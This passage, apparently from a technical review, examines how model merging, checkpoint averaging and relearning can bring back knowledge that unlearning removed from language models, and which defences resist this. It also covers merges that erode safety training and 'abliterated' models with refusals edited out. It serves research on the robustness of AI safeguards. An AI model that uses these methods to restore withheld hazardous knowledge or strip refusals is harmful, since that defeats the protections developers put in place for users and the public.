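| Noise, parallel | Never had the skill | under 1% | 14% |
| Noise, sequential | Never had the skill | 5% | 35% |

In the colour results, more of the skill returned when the other model had once had it, which could be evidence of traces. But the noise results show a similar advantage even though the other model had never had the skill. In both sequential merges, one model had been trained directly from the other, and such pairs may merge better than two models trained separately from a common starting point.

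This exposes a flaw in the control merge. An unlearned model is trained directly from θ₀, whereas a retain-only model is a separate branch from the same base, so the retain-only merge could regain less even if θᵤ contains no traces of the knowledge. A useful second control would be to merge θ₀ with the pre-exposure checkpoint it was trained from, since those two models are also directly related and the earlier one never had the knowledge. The earlier checkpoint also lacks what the retain set taught, so the match is imperfect, but recovery well above both controls would be much harder to attribute to the donor.

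### Paths between retrained and unlearned models

Another approach compares θᵤ directly with a model that never saw the data, without using the old checkpoint. Cheng and Amiri mixed retrained and unlearned models in varying proportions on TOFU. For most methods, utility stayed fairly stable as the proportions changed, but the forgetting scores did not change smoothly. Only NPO gave a smooth path. They conclude that most unlearned models work differently inside from retrained ones, even when the two are about equally useful, with NPO as the exception.

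Their reasoning draws on *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022), which calls two models mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave both unaffected. For example, changing the background should not affect two image classifiers that both rely on an object's shape. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two models that both do well on a dataset must rely on different mechanisms if there is a barrier between them even after allowing for reordered units. They prove this for a simplified network with one hidden layer and support it with experiments on larger image classifiers.

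In one of those experiments, they trained classifiers on pictures where the position of a small box gave away the class, then fine-tuned them on pictures without boxes. With small or medium training steps, the fine-tuned model usually stayed connected to the original and still relied on the boxes when they reappeared. With large steps, a barrier appeared between the two models and the fine-tuned model's behaviour changed. The result with small and medium steps resembles suppression, because fine-tuning without boxes had left the old mechanism available.

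The conjecture doesn't work in reverse, since Lubana and colleagues explicitly allow that models with different mechanisms can be connected. NPO's smooth path is therefore compatible with real removal but doesn't establish it. The uneven paths are also weaker evidence than they seem. Forget quality compares a model with the retrained one, so the retrained end of the path gets a near-perfect score. If the unlearned end scores close to zero, the score has to drop somewhere between them, whatever the mechanisms. A different mechanism also doesn't have to mean that the knowledge survived, since a method could destroy the facts in a way that retraining never would.

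The NPO result suggests a test. If NPO models resemble retrained ones, merging them with θ₀ should restore about as much knowledge as merging a retain-only model with θ₀ does. The other methods should show a larger gap relative to the retain-only model.

### What would count as suppression or removal?

Suppression here means that θᵤ still contains the knowledge but its outputs don't reveal it. Removal means that θᵤ contains no more of the knowledge than a model that never saw the data.

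| Result | Most reasonable reading |
|---|---|
| Knowledge returns when θᵤ is merged with θ₀, with no control | Neither, since the donor could have supplied it |
| The control merge also fails on the retain set | Neither, since the control is broken |
| θᵤ regains clearly more than both controls from similar starting points | Suppression is likely |
| Unrelated training restores knowledge to θᵤ but not to a retain-only model | Strong evidence of suppression |
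| θᵤ and the retain-only model regain the same amount in a merge | Compatible with removal, but also with traces the merge can't reveal |
| θᵤ also matches the retain-only model under prompts, unrelated training and activation tests | The best available evidence of removal |

Evidence for removal is always provisional, because a better test might find traces that earlier ones missed. A single well-controlled recovery is enough to show suppression, but only for the facts that came back. Unlearning may remove some facts completely and only suppress others, so evaluators should report results for each fact as well as the average.

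## Which merging recipes are in use, and what would each do to a removal?

Four widely used merging recipes are plain averaging, spherical averaging, TIES and DARE. Plain averaging with a model that lacks the removal shrinks all of the removal's weight changes by the same fraction, and spherical averaging does almost the same. TIES can keep some of these changes at full size while deleting others. DARE deletes changes at random and enlarges the rest, so the removal survives on average. TIES and DARE both work with changes from a base model that the user specifies, and either can cancel most of the removal if the user specifies the wrong one.

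### How people merge open models

Arcee AI's *mergekit* is a widely used free program for merging language models. It runs on an ordinary processor, or on a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory, so merging doesn't need the hardware that training does. According to *Arcee's MergeKit* (2024), people had already used it to merge thousands of models.

The user describes the merge in a short configuration file, which specifies the method, the models and, for most methods, which model is the base. Each of the other models, the donors, gets a weight that sets how much it counts. Some methods also need a density, the share of a donor's changes to keep. An example in Hugging Face's *Merge Large Language Models with mergekit* has Mistral-7B as its base and three donors, two of them with weights of 0.4 and 0.3 and a density of 0.53. Judging by their names, two of the donors are themselves merges.

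Mergekit can apply different settings to different layers, or copy whole layers from one model. A method such as RMU changes only three layers, so copying those three from the old checkpoint undoes the removal completely. In Zephyr-7B, which has 32 layers, this happens even though about 90% of the merged model's layers come from the unlearned model.

After a merge, mergekit drafts a model card, the page that describes a model on Hugging Face. The user can edit or replace the draft. Hugging Face also stores tags that link a model to its parents. A tag gives the parent's name but not the version of its weights. If a developer replaces θ₀ with θᵤ under the same name, the tag won't show which one was used in a merge.

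### How common are merges?

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found merges considerably rarer than other kinds of derived model. Cebrian (2026), in *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, used the same data, a snapshot from July 2025. Cebrian counted 22,928 links from text-generating parent models to fine-tunes, 11,594 to merges and 10,487 to quantized versions, which store the weights at lower precision.

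Each of the 11,594 links connects a merged model to one of its several parents. If every merge had two text-generating parents, the links would mean about 5,800 merged models, a tiny share of everything on the site. This is compatible with Crisostomi's estimate that merges make up 30% of a public leaderboard, because people submit models to a leaderboard when they hope to rank well.

The true number is probably higher, since *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) found that fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face name a parent. Laufer and colleagues also found a model card for 67% of models, and a derived model's card was on average about half as long as its parent's.

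Many users now get models from someone other than the original developer. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes a growing layer of intermediaries who fine-tune, quantize and repackage other people's models. A removal by the original developer reaches these users only if the intermediaries switch to the new checkpoint and don't mix the old one back in.

### Plain and spherical averages

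A made-up model with four weights shows what each recipe does. One team trains the old checkpoint to write better code. A developer later applies unlearning to the same checkpoint, and the team then merges its coding model with the unlearned one.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old checkpoint, θ₀ | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Removal vector, u | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
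| Coding change, f | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Unlearned model, θ₀ + u | 1.4 | 1.2 | −1.1 | 1.3 |
| Coding model, θ₀ + f | 2.1 | 1.4 | −0.7 | 0.5 |

An equal-weight average gives θ₀ + 0.5u + 0.5f, which halves the removal update u even though the old checkpoint was not an input to the merge.

Spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP, treats the two sets of weights as arrows from the origin and moves along the arc between them. If Ω is the angle between the arrows and t is the coding model's share, the merged model is

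[sin((1 − t)Ω) / sin Ω] θᵤ + [sin(tΩ) / sin Ω] (θ₀ + f).

The arc is meant to avoid the shortening that comes from averaging arrows that point in different directions. Here Ω is about 25.5°. At t = 0.5, each model is multiplied by 0.513, compared with 0.5 in the plain average, so the removal keeps 51% of its strength.

As the angle shrinks, the two factors approach 1 − t and t. Common unlearning methods change the weights so little that a spherical merge of θᵤ with θ₀ is practically a weighted average. Mergekit also requires a base model for this merge, and t = 0 returns that model. A user who mistakenly names θ₀ as the base and sets t to 0.25, expecting a quarter of the old checkpoint, would get three quarters of it.

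Another mergekit method, nearswap, mixes two models only where their weights are similar. An unlearned model and its old checkpoint have similar weights almost everywhere, so nearswap would mix nearly all their weights.

### TIES: trim, elect signs, average

TIES works with each donor's changes from the base. If the team correctly declares θ₀ as the base, the unlearned model's changes are u and the coding model's are f. With a density of 0.5, the merge proceeds as follows:

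1. **Trim.** Keep the larger half of each donor's changes and set the rest to zero. This turns u into (−0.6, 0, 0, 0.3) and f into (0, 0.4, 0, −0.5).
2. **Elect signs.** For each weight, add up the remaining changes and take the sign of the total. For weight 4, 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the negative sign wins.
3. **Average.** Discard changes with the losing sign, average those that remain for each weight, and add the result to the base. The total change is (−0.6, 0.4, 0, −0.5).

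The merge keeps the removal's largest change in full. Trimming deletes the two smallest changes, and the merge drops the remaining one because the coding model changed that weight more in the opposite direction. Whether the merged model still behaves as if it had forgotten depends on which of these changes caused the forgetting.

Trimming compares a donor's changes only with each other, so a removal made of small changes is at no disadvantage in that step. In the vote, however, a fine-tune that moved the weights further would probably override the removal in most conflicts.

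### DARE: drop at random, rescale

DARE also starts from each donor's changes. It sets each change to zero with probability p and divides the others by 1 − p. This preserves each change on average, and Hugging Face explains that the model's expected outputs therefore stay roughly the same.

In a model with four weights, the result depends heavily on which changes are dropped. With p = 0.5, one draw might turn u into (0, 0.4, 0, 0.6), losing its largest change, and another might turn it into (−1.2, 0, −0.2, 0). Across billions of weights these differences mostly average out, but some random error remains. Its expected squared length is p/(1 − p) times that of u, so the error is about as long as the removal vector at p = 0.5 and about three times as long at p = 0.9. A random vector as long as the task vector had no effect in Ilharco and colleagues' toxicity test, so moderate dropping may do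 little harm, but the effect of dropping at p = 0.9 is harder to judge.

The merge then multiplies each donor's changes by that donor's weight. In Hugging Face's example, a removal in the donor with weight 0.4 would enter the merge at about 40% strength. mergekit also offers a version of DARE that includes the sign vote from TIES, in which the removal can be outvoted as before.

### What a wrongly declared base changes

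If the team wrongly specifies the unlearned model as the base, the coding model's changes become f − u, here (0.7, 0.2, 0.4, −0.8). The next table shows how much of the original removal, (−0.6, 0.2, −0.1, 0.3), is left after merging. For DARE, each donor has a weight of 1.

| Recipe | Correct base, θ₀ | Wrong base, θᵤ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average, equal shares | (−0.3, 0.1, −0.05, 0.15) | The same, because this method ignores the base |
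| TIES, density 0.5 | (−0.6, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0.2, −0.1, 0) |
| DARE, averaged over many draws | (−0.6, 0.2, −0.1, 0.3) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |

With the wrong base, TIES keeps the changes of 0.7 and −0.8. Adding them to the unlearned model sets weights 1 and 4 to their values in the coding model. Unlearning had changed those two weights the most, and they make up 90% of the removal vector's squared length. Reversing a large change produces a large difference from the base, and trimming keeps large differences. A low density therefore gives less protection than it seems to, because the few changes that TIES keeps may undo most of the removal.

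### Merging published models at random

Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, tested how well such recipes work on published models. They downloaded 12 public fine-tunes of each of four base models, two Llama and two Qwen. The fine-tunes were made for purposes including medicine, finance, coding and Italian. For each base model, they merged random groups of 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 fine-tunes, with 15 groups of each size, and then all 12. They scored every merged model on 16 standard benchmarks.

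They compared task arithmetic, TIES and Model Stock with TSV-Merge, Iso-C and Subspace Boosting. The last three break each layer's changes into separate directions and then realign or rebalance them. The table gives the average change in accuracy from the base model, in percentage points.

| Method | 2 models merged | 6 models merged | 12 models merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +0.74 | +1.02 |
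| TIES | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.09 | +0.13 |
| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | −4.52 | −0.37 | +1.07 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −2.04 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.97 | −5.36 |

Only a quarter of the individual fine-tunes beat their base model, but every task-arithmetic merge of six or more did. For three of the four bases, merging all 12 also beat the best single fine-tune. The gains were small. Hitit and colleagues attribute the newer methods' failures to conflicts between unrelated donor models, and found almost no loss when they merged only models for mathematics and medicine.

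They did not test unlearning, but we can work out the effect from their settings. Suppose one of the 12 donors had gone through a removal, while the base and the other 11 still had the knowledge. Their version of TIES divides the sum of the surviving changes by the number of donors, even where only one contributes, and then multiplies the result by 0.1. A change that survived both the trimming and the vote would keep 0.1/12 of its size, or less than 1%. The merged model would probably have the knowledge, since it would be almost identical to a base that has it.

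Model Stock averages the donors, then moves the average back towards the base. With N donors at a typical angle θ to each other, the average gets a weight of t = N cos θ / (1 + (N − 1) cos θ), and the base gets the rest. If cos θ is 0.1 and N is 12, t is 0.57, so each donor's changes shrink to about 5% of their original size (0.57/12).

Task arithmetic is harder to assess. Hitit and colleagues give a formula that adds every donor's changes at full strength, which would preserve the removal in the weights. But they also attribute the method's success to effectively averaging the changes, which would leave only a twelfth of the removal.

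Each of their four pools also included at least one "abliterated" model, which someone had edited to stop it refusing requests. That edit is close to a removal, and a merge with ordinary models could bring the refusals back. None of the 16 benchmarks tests for refusals, so the accuracy figures don't show whether this happened.

### Averaging checkpoints during training

Developers also average checkpoints from a single training run. Song and Zheng trace this practice to stochastic weight averaging, which produced models that performed better on new data. The average can include checkpoints from both before and after the unlearning. If three of the last ten checkpoints predate the unlearning and the other seven contain the full removal vector u, the average of all ten contains only 0.7u.

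A running average can retain even more of the old weights. After each training step, it keeps a fraction d of its previous value, called the decay, and takes the remaining 1 − d from the current weights:

mₙ = d mₙ₋₁ + (1 − d)θₙ.

Here θₙ are the model's weights after n steps of unlearning. If the running average equals θ₀ when unlearning starts, the coefficient of θ₀ in the average after n steps is dⁿ, where d is the decay. After 500 steps, that coefficient is under 0.01 with a decay of 0.99, about 0.61 with 0.999, and about 0.95 with 0.9999.

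The other 39% doesn't all come from the finished unlearned model either, because it includes every intermediate step. If unlearning moves the weights in a straight line at constant speed, the fraction of u in the running average is

1 − d(1 − dⁿ) / (n(1 − d)),

which is about 0.21 for a decay of 0.999 and 500 steps. The current weights then contain the whole removal, while the average is missing 79% of it. If the developer tests the current weights but releases the averaged ones, the test results will describe a different model from the one people use.

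Further training gradually corrects this. If the weights stayed at θᵤ, the missing part would fall below 5% after about 2,750 more steps. Restarting the average from θᵤ would correct it immediately.

### Merging two unlearned models on purpose

Merging can also improve a removal. *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry in a competition to remove sensitive documents from OLMo-7B, an open language model. The team trained two unlearned versions using NPO and two penalties that protect retained data, with different settings for each version. Training removed too much from one version and too little from the other, and the team merged the two with TIES.

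A membership inference attack tries to distinguish the removed documents from ones the model never saw. The AUC measures its success as the probability that it ranks a random removed document above a random unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 means the attack does no better than chance, while values near 0 or 1 both reveal the removal. The task score combines forgetting with performance on retained data. The overall score averages the task score, MMLU, and a privacy score that is highest at an AUC of 0.5.

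| Model, in the team's own tests | Task score | Attack AUC | MMLU | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgot too much | 0.968 | 0.022 | 0.431 | 0.481 |
| Forgot too little | 0.659 | 0.818 | 0.491 | 0.504 |
| Merged with TIES | 0.939 | 0.501 | 0.480 | 0.806 |

The merged model kept nearly all of the stronger version's task score and most of the weaker version's general knowledge. Neither parent was the old checkpoint, but the weaker one had forgotten too little, so merging it in could still have restored some of the removed material. A density of 0.8 gave a better balance than 0.6 or 1. Xu and colleagues suggest that 0.6 discarded changes needed to retain knowledge, while 1 let in too much of the weaker removal.

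The team did not repeat its near-perfect privacy result on the organizers' unreleased data. It came second of 26 there, with a task score of 0.944 but a privacy score of only 0.048 out of 1, and an overall score of 0.487. The balance between the two versions seems to have been specific to the data the team used to find it.

The merged model also had damage that the main scores did not show. When asked which city the Eiffel Tower is in, it repeated the digit 6. It scored 0.35 on 50 common-knowledge questions written to resemble the forget set, compared with 0.88 for the original model.

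The choice of recipe also mattered, since a linear merge of the same two versions scored 0.244 overall, worse than either parent. One possible reason is that the team trained each version as a LoRA adapter, which stores a weight change as the product of two smaller matrices. Averaging the matrices separately doesn't average their products. For example, 1 × 1 and −1 × −1 both equal 1, but averaging the factors gives 0 × 0. Two adapters containing the same removal could therefore lose it when merged. The team used the same random seed for both adapters, which makes complete cancellation unlikely here.

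In *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025) found that an image generator lost the ability to draw unrelated things when they removed 12 artistic styles or objects one after another. They therefore removed each concept from a fresh copy of the original model and merged the copies with TIES. This preserved other abilities better than any other general-purpose remedy they tried. A plain average of the 12 copies would leave each removal at a twelfth of its strength. TIES avoids this wherever the removals changed different weights, because it averages only the changes that remain for each weight.

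### Which reversals have researchers observed?

The direct evidence that merging restores removed knowledge comes from researchers who deliberately mixed an unlearned model with its original. Wang and colleagues did this with language models and measured how much of the removed text returned. Lee, Mai and colleagues did it with image generators. For many concepts, the images hardly changed over a wide range of mixes, until the unlearned model's share passed a certain point and the removed concept abruptly disappeared. Below that point, the merged model could still draw the removed concept.

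The closest evidence on the more elaborate recipes concerns safety training. In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) merged general chat models with less safe specialist models, choosing the settings that gave the best accuracy in the specialist subject.

| Model | Safety, science pair | Accuracy, science pair | Safety, biology pair | Accuracy, biology pair |
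|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chat model | 91.5 | 49.6 | 97.9 | 68.9 |
| Specialist | 64.8 | 53.1 | 48.3 | 71.8 |
| TIES merge | 72.7 | 53.7 | 89.3 | 74.1 |
| DARE merge with sign vote | 72.9 | 53.3 | 89.3 | 74.1 |
| SLERP merge | 75.1 | 53.7 | 82.3 | 74.1 |

All six merges were more accurate than both of their parents but less safe than the general model, so checking accuracy alone would have missed the drop in safety. When Hammoud and colleagues tuned the TIES weights automatically on specialist questions alone, the science merge's safety score fell to 61.6, below both parents. Adding safety questions to the tuning data raised it to 78.1. Merging could undo a removal in the same way if developers choose the merge weights without testing on the forget set, although refusing unsafe requests is different from lacking knowledge.

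| Route by which knowledge could return | Basis |
|---|---|
| Plain mix of an unlearned model with its original | Observed in language models and image generators |
| SLERP, TIES or DARE with a model that lacks the removal | Arithmetic, plus similar losses of safety training |
| Wrongly declared base model | Arithmetic |
| Checkpoint average that spans the removal | Arithmetic |
| Accidental merge by someone unaware of the removal | Inference from how people merge models |

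An accidental reversal would be easy to miss in publicly shared models. To notice it, the person merging would have to know that one parent model had gone through unlearning and another had not, and then test for the removed material. Most models on Hugging Face don't even list their parent models.

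## Can a removal be made to survive merging?

A developer can alter an unlearned model so that mixing it with the old checkpoint produces a model that doesn't work. That would stop many careless merges. But every such defence fails as the old checkpoint's share approaches 1, because the merged model then approaches the old checkpoint itself. The evidence is also indirect, because researchers tested the defences designed for unlearning with relearning or privacy attacks, and tested the defences designed against merging on models that hadn't unlearned anything.

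The merged model is θ₀ + (1 − w)u, so a removal can survive either because the weakened vector (1 − w)u still suppresses the knowledge or because the merged model is too damaged to be worth using.

To make a removal survive merging, a developer could apply unlearning more strongly than the removal alone requires. If a removal works at strength 1, applying it at strength 4/3 leaves a strength of 1 after a merge at w = 0.25. Surviving an equal merge (w = 0.5) takes strength 2, and surviving w = 0.9 takes strength 10. This soon becomes harmful, because stronger unlearning also does more damage to other abilities, as *Platonic Task Arithmetic* found. Most of the defences below would work by disrupting the merge instead.

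### Noise, distance and a barrier

Siddiqui and colleagues proposed three methods that push the unlearned weights away from the originals. One adds random noise to every weight, then fine-tunes on the retain set to repair the damage. Another trains the model to lower its loss on the retain set while increasing the Euclidean distance between its weights and the originals.

Their remaining method, taken from Lubana and colleagues, builds a barrier of high loss. It lowers the current model's loss on the retain set and raises the loss of the model halfway between the current and original weights, on both retained and removed pictures. The halfway loss has a coefficient of only 0.001 in training, and the method ignores it once it exceeds 50.

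The table compares added noise with Catastrophic Forgetting, which shrinks the weights during further training. It gives results for each before and after fine-tuning on only the retained pictures. The model retrained from scratch scored just under 50% on the removed pictures both before and after.

| Method and passes through the retain set | Test pictures, unlearned | Removed pictures, unlearned | Test pictures, after fine-tuning | Removed pictures, after fine-tuning |
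|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic Forgetting, 1 pass | 93.8% | 100% | 93.7% | 100% |
| Catastrophic Forgetting, 100 passes | 88.2% | 41.8% | 92.8% | 66.1% |
| Added noise, 1 pass | 84.5% | 43.5% | 90.1% | 61.1% |
| Added noise, 100 passes | 86.0% | 45.8% | 89.6% | 58.6% |

Noise gives most of its protection after a single pass, but it lowers test accuracy by several points, which fine-tuning doesn't fully restore. Across their experiments, Siddiqui and colleagues found that the methods that best resisted relearning had the lowest test accuracy.

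The distance reward did about as well as noise on CIFAR-10, but it may need retuning for each model, since the same settings left a network almost twice the size susceptible to relearning. The barrier method was weaker than the other two on CIFAR-10 but did well on CIFAR-100. Applying either the distance reward or the barrier method after SCRUB made the model more resistant than SCRUB alone, so a developer could keep an existing unlearning method and add one of these as a second stage.

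All these scores concern relearning. Siddiqui and colleagues mixed weights only to diagnose why some methods resisted relearning, so we have to infer from the methods themselves how they would affect a merge.

A merge scales down added noise along with everything else in u, so the noise does less to spoil the merge as the old checkpoint's share grows. At w = 0.9, for example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 shrinks to 0.002. The distance reward might not spoil a merge at all, because training can increase the distance by moving the weights in directions where the loss is flat.

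The midpoint barrier is the most directly relevant, but it penalizes only one merge weight. If w is the old checkpoint's share of the merge and the extra loss follows a parabola, 4w(1 − w) times its height at the midpoint, then the loss is 75% of full height at w = 0.25, 36% at w = 0.1 and 19% at w = 0.05. A removal that can be undone by a small share of the old checkpoint would therefore get little protection. Penalizing several merge weights would be a natural extension.

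### Is distance the right target?

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues replied that which weights move matters more than how far they move. Their measure, the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG), compares the unlearning update with the weights that matter most for the forget data and those that matter most for the retain data.

Take a weight Wᵢⱼ, which multiplies input j of a layer. Let pⱼ be the typical size of that input on forget-set text and qⱼ its size on retained text. The weight's importance to each is

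Fᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| pⱼ / (qⱼ + ε) and Rᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| qⱼ / (pⱼ + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If D holds the squared change in every weight, then

FRAG = cos(F, D) − γ cos(R, D),

where cos is the cosine similarity and Chen and colleagues set γ to 1. A high score means that the update fell mostly on weights that matter to the forget set and spared those that matter to the retain set.

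For example, if three weights of size 1 have p = (4, 1, 1) and q = (1, 1, 4), then F is about (4, 1, 0.25) and R is about (0.25, 1, 4). Changing only the first weight by 0.5 gives a FRAG of 0.97 − 0.06 = 0.91. Changing all three by 0.5 moves the model 1.7 times as far but gives a FRAG of 0.73 − 0.73 = 0.

The gradient for a weight is proportional to the input it multiplies, so fine-tuning on retained text can barely change a weight whose input is near zero on that text. An edit to that weight should therefore last. Chen and colleagues note that the argument weakens if the fine-tuning data includes forget-set material, which activates those inputs again.

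Even under that harder test, FRAG predicted relearning better than distance did. Its rank correlation with the amount of knowledge regained was −0.78, compared with −0.36 for distance, and was still −0.74 without the models from the paper's own pruning method. FRAG distinguishes selective updates from diffuse ones better than it ranks diffuse methods, such as NPO and RMU, against each other.

They illustrate their objection to distance with a noise experiment. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.004 to the MLP weights of Qwen2.5-14B moved the model by 404, close to the 443 of their pruning method. Its WMDP cybersecurity score fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%, so the noise had removed almost nothing. The experiment shows that a model can move a large distance and still keep its knowledge. It doesn't refute Siddiqui and colleagues' method, which used stronger noise, relative to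 a much smaller network, and followed it with repair training.

The pruning method, Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP), applies the same idea. Within each row of a weight matrix, it scores each weight by its rank on F minus β times its rank on R, plus a bonus for large weights. It then sets the top-scoring few percent to zero. A higher β protects the retain set more. The next table gives results for Llama-3.2-1B, averaged over TOFU's three forget sets. Lower extraction strength means the model can reproduce less of the removed text.

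| Model | Extraction strength, unlearned | After training on retain data | After training on forget and retain data | Utility, unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain-only model | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.071 | 0.596 |
| NPO | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.331 | 0.487 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.742 | 0.561 |
| FRP, β = 0.15 | 0.099 | 0.133 | 0.201 | 0.494 |
| FRP, β = 0 | 0.055 | 0.079 | 0.104 | 0.384 |

FRP resists relearning far better than RMU but leaves a less useful model. On Qwen2.5-14B, FRP cut the cybersecurity score to 42.9%, and the score was still 41.7% after training on retain data. The loss of usefulness also appeared on this model, where FRP lowered the MMLU score from 78.8% to 66.8%, while RMU lowered it by less than a point.

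Chen and colleagues tested only relearning, and their reasoning doesn't carry over to merging. Fine-tuning can change a weight only when the data activates its input, but a merge uses no data and reverses the same fraction of every change. A weight that FRP set to zero returns to w times its original value, or a quarter of it at w = 0.25. There is also no obvious reason for the loss to peak partway between the two checkpoints, since the deleted weights return gradually as w increases. The merge would probably recover some of the lost utility and tempt an engineer to keep the merged model.

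FRP may do better under TIES if the user correctly specifies θ₀ as the base. Its changes are few and large, so they should survive trimming and usually determine the chosen sign where they conflict with an ordinary fine-tune.

### Moving weights without changing outputs

A developer can also use the network's symmetries to move weights a long way without affecting what the model does. For example, a hidden unit that replaces negative values with zero might have an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 2, so it doubles any positive input. Multiplying the incoming weight by 10 and dividing the outgoing one by 10 gives weights of 10 and 0.2, and the unit still doubles positive inputs. But averaging the old and new weights equally gives 5.5 and 1.1, so the merged unit multiplies positive inputs by 6.05 instead of 2.

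*WARP* (Maheri, Cadet et al., 2025) uses such moves, called teleportation in the paper, to protect privacy. Someone who has the model from before and after unlearning can compare the two to infer which data the developer removed. WARP makes this harder by moving the weights before or during unlearning. It searches for a move that reduces the forget set's gradients and increases the distance from θ₀, while keeping the loss on the retain set within a chosen tolerance.

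Maheri and colleagues tested the method against privacy attacks rather than merges, using six unlearning algorithms on image classifiers. It reduced the attacker's advantage by up to 64% when the attacker could see only the model's outputs, and by up to 92% when the attacker could also read the weights.

WARP's effect on a merge would depend on how it changes the weights. Rescaling or reordering units should spoil an average, as in the example above. But the main version of WARP changes each layer only in directions that retained inputs hardly use. For example, if an input is always zero on retained data, the weight attached to it can change by 10 without affecting the outputs on that data. An equal merge would leave a change of 5, which wouldn't affect them either. This version therefore adds distance between the two models without necessarily creating a barrier on retained data, and a merge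 could still work well enough to bring the removed data back.

### Models designed not to merge

A separate line of research tries to stop people from taking a fine-tuned model's skills by merging it into their own. *Model Unmerging* (2025) distinguishes methods that detect a merge afterwards from those that make it fail, and proposes MergeLock, a method of the second kind.

Wei, Yu and Sakuma (2025), in *Disrupting Model Merging*, rely on the same kind of symmetry. They reorder the units in each MLP so that the weights end up as far as possible from those of the shared pretrained model. They also multiply some attention weights by random factors and divide the matching weights by the same factors. Neither change alters the model's outputs.

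The protection was very effective against ordinary merges. A Llama 2 model that classified emotions in text with 99.8% accuracy scored 97.6% after an unprotected merge but only 21.4% after a protected one. Protection also damaged the skills that the merged model took from both original models. When Wei and colleagues merged a car classifier with a texture classifier, protection cut the merged model's score from 70.6% to 0.6% on cars and from 77.1% to 2.1% on textures.

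They also varied how strongly they added the two models' task vectors. At the lowest setting, 0.3, the merge is equivalent to a mix of 30% protected model, 30% other fine-tune and 40% pretrained model. Even then, accuracy for a protected satellite-image classifier stayed below 25%, compared with over 60% without protection, so a barrier of this kind can evidently extend beyond the middle of the line.

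*Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) describes MergeGuard, which first trains the model with a penalty on large weights, spreading the skill over more of them, and then subtracts a small part of the task vector from selected weights. This changes the model's outputs, but the protected model loses less than 1.5% of its accuracy. Merging reduced a Gemma 2 model's score on school mathematics from 69.6% to 1.5%.

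The closest parallel to protecting a removal is TRAP². Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape*, train an update v to work at full size and fail at any other. For base weights θ, they minimize

L(θ + v) − λ E[L(θ + sv) / s],

where λ sets the balance and E is an average over random scales s, drawn from a range that leaves out a margin δ on either side of 1. Dividing by s strengthens the training signal for small scales. Across eight image tasks, the protected updates averaged 88.1% accuracy at full size, the same as ordinary ones, and accuracy collapsed when Jang and colleagues rescaled them.

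Merging an unlearned model with θ₀ rescales the removal vector in this way, with s = 1 − w. A developer could in principle train u so that the model works on the retain set at s = 1 and fails at smaller scales. But training wouldn't penalize merges with w below the margin δ, so the protection would miss the removed knowledge if it returns at such a small w.

Wei and colleagues' method and MergeLock rely on matching changes throughout the full weights, so they don't suit a removal stored as a LoRA adapter. When Jang and colleagues applied two versions of MergeLock to adapters alone, average accuracy fell from 88.1% to about 6% with one version and about 4% with the other, even without a merge. TRAP² works on adapters because it builds in the protection during training.

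Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* that protections of this general kind can be defeated, so they are better suited to preventing accidents than to stopping a determined person.

Unlearning also reverses the problem that anti-merging methods address. Those methods protect a skill contained in the update. Shrinking the update to nothing leaves the base model, which lacks the skill, so the owner loses nothing. In unlearning, the base model θ₀ has the knowledge, so shrinking the update to nothing restores what the developer wanted to withhold.

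### What new weights cannot change

No barrier can extend all the way to θ₀. The loss changes continuously with the weights, so merges with w close enough to 1 must work nearly as well as the old checkpoint and will also have its knowledge. If θ₀ has been published, anyone who has it can also run it directly, without merging.

A barrier can prevent someone from combining the old knowledge and the new abilities in a single model. Suppose the developer adds improvements g after the removal, and plain merges work only above w = 0.9. Those merges contain less than a tenth of g, so they are much less attractive than a merge at w = 0.25, which would keep three quarters. But someone with both models can still use them side by side, the old one for facts and the new one for reasoning.

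A barrier could be more useful against accidents. An engineer who averages two checkpoints to recover lost skills will probably try moderate shares, find the merged model broken and give up. A running average of weights from before and after the unlearning would also visibly fail ordinary tests.

The same barrier would block useful merges. If a developer reorders the units in θᵤ, a coding vector from a fine-tune of θ₀ no longer matches them, so a team could not add it even if it was computed with the correct base. Fine-tunes made from the protected θᵤ would share its new order and should still merge with one another. Teams would have to rebuild their older fine-tunes from θᵤ, which would also avoid the risk of restoring the unlearned knowledge.

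### Withholding the checkpoint or filtering the data

If θ₀ has never left the company, keeping it private protects against outside merges better than any change to θᵤ, because outsiders can't merge with weights they don't have. Keeping θ₀ private doesn't reduce the model's accuracy. It also makes the privacy attacks that WARP addresses harder, since those attacks compare θ₀ with θᵤ.

However, the developer has to withhold more than one file. Fine-tunes of θ₀, compressed copies and checkpoints saved partway through unlearning can all contain the knowledge. A developer who publishes an unlearned model and also offers the removal as a separate adapter has in effect published the old checkpoint, because anyone can subtract the removal vector u from the unlearned model to recover it (θ₀ = θᵤ − u).

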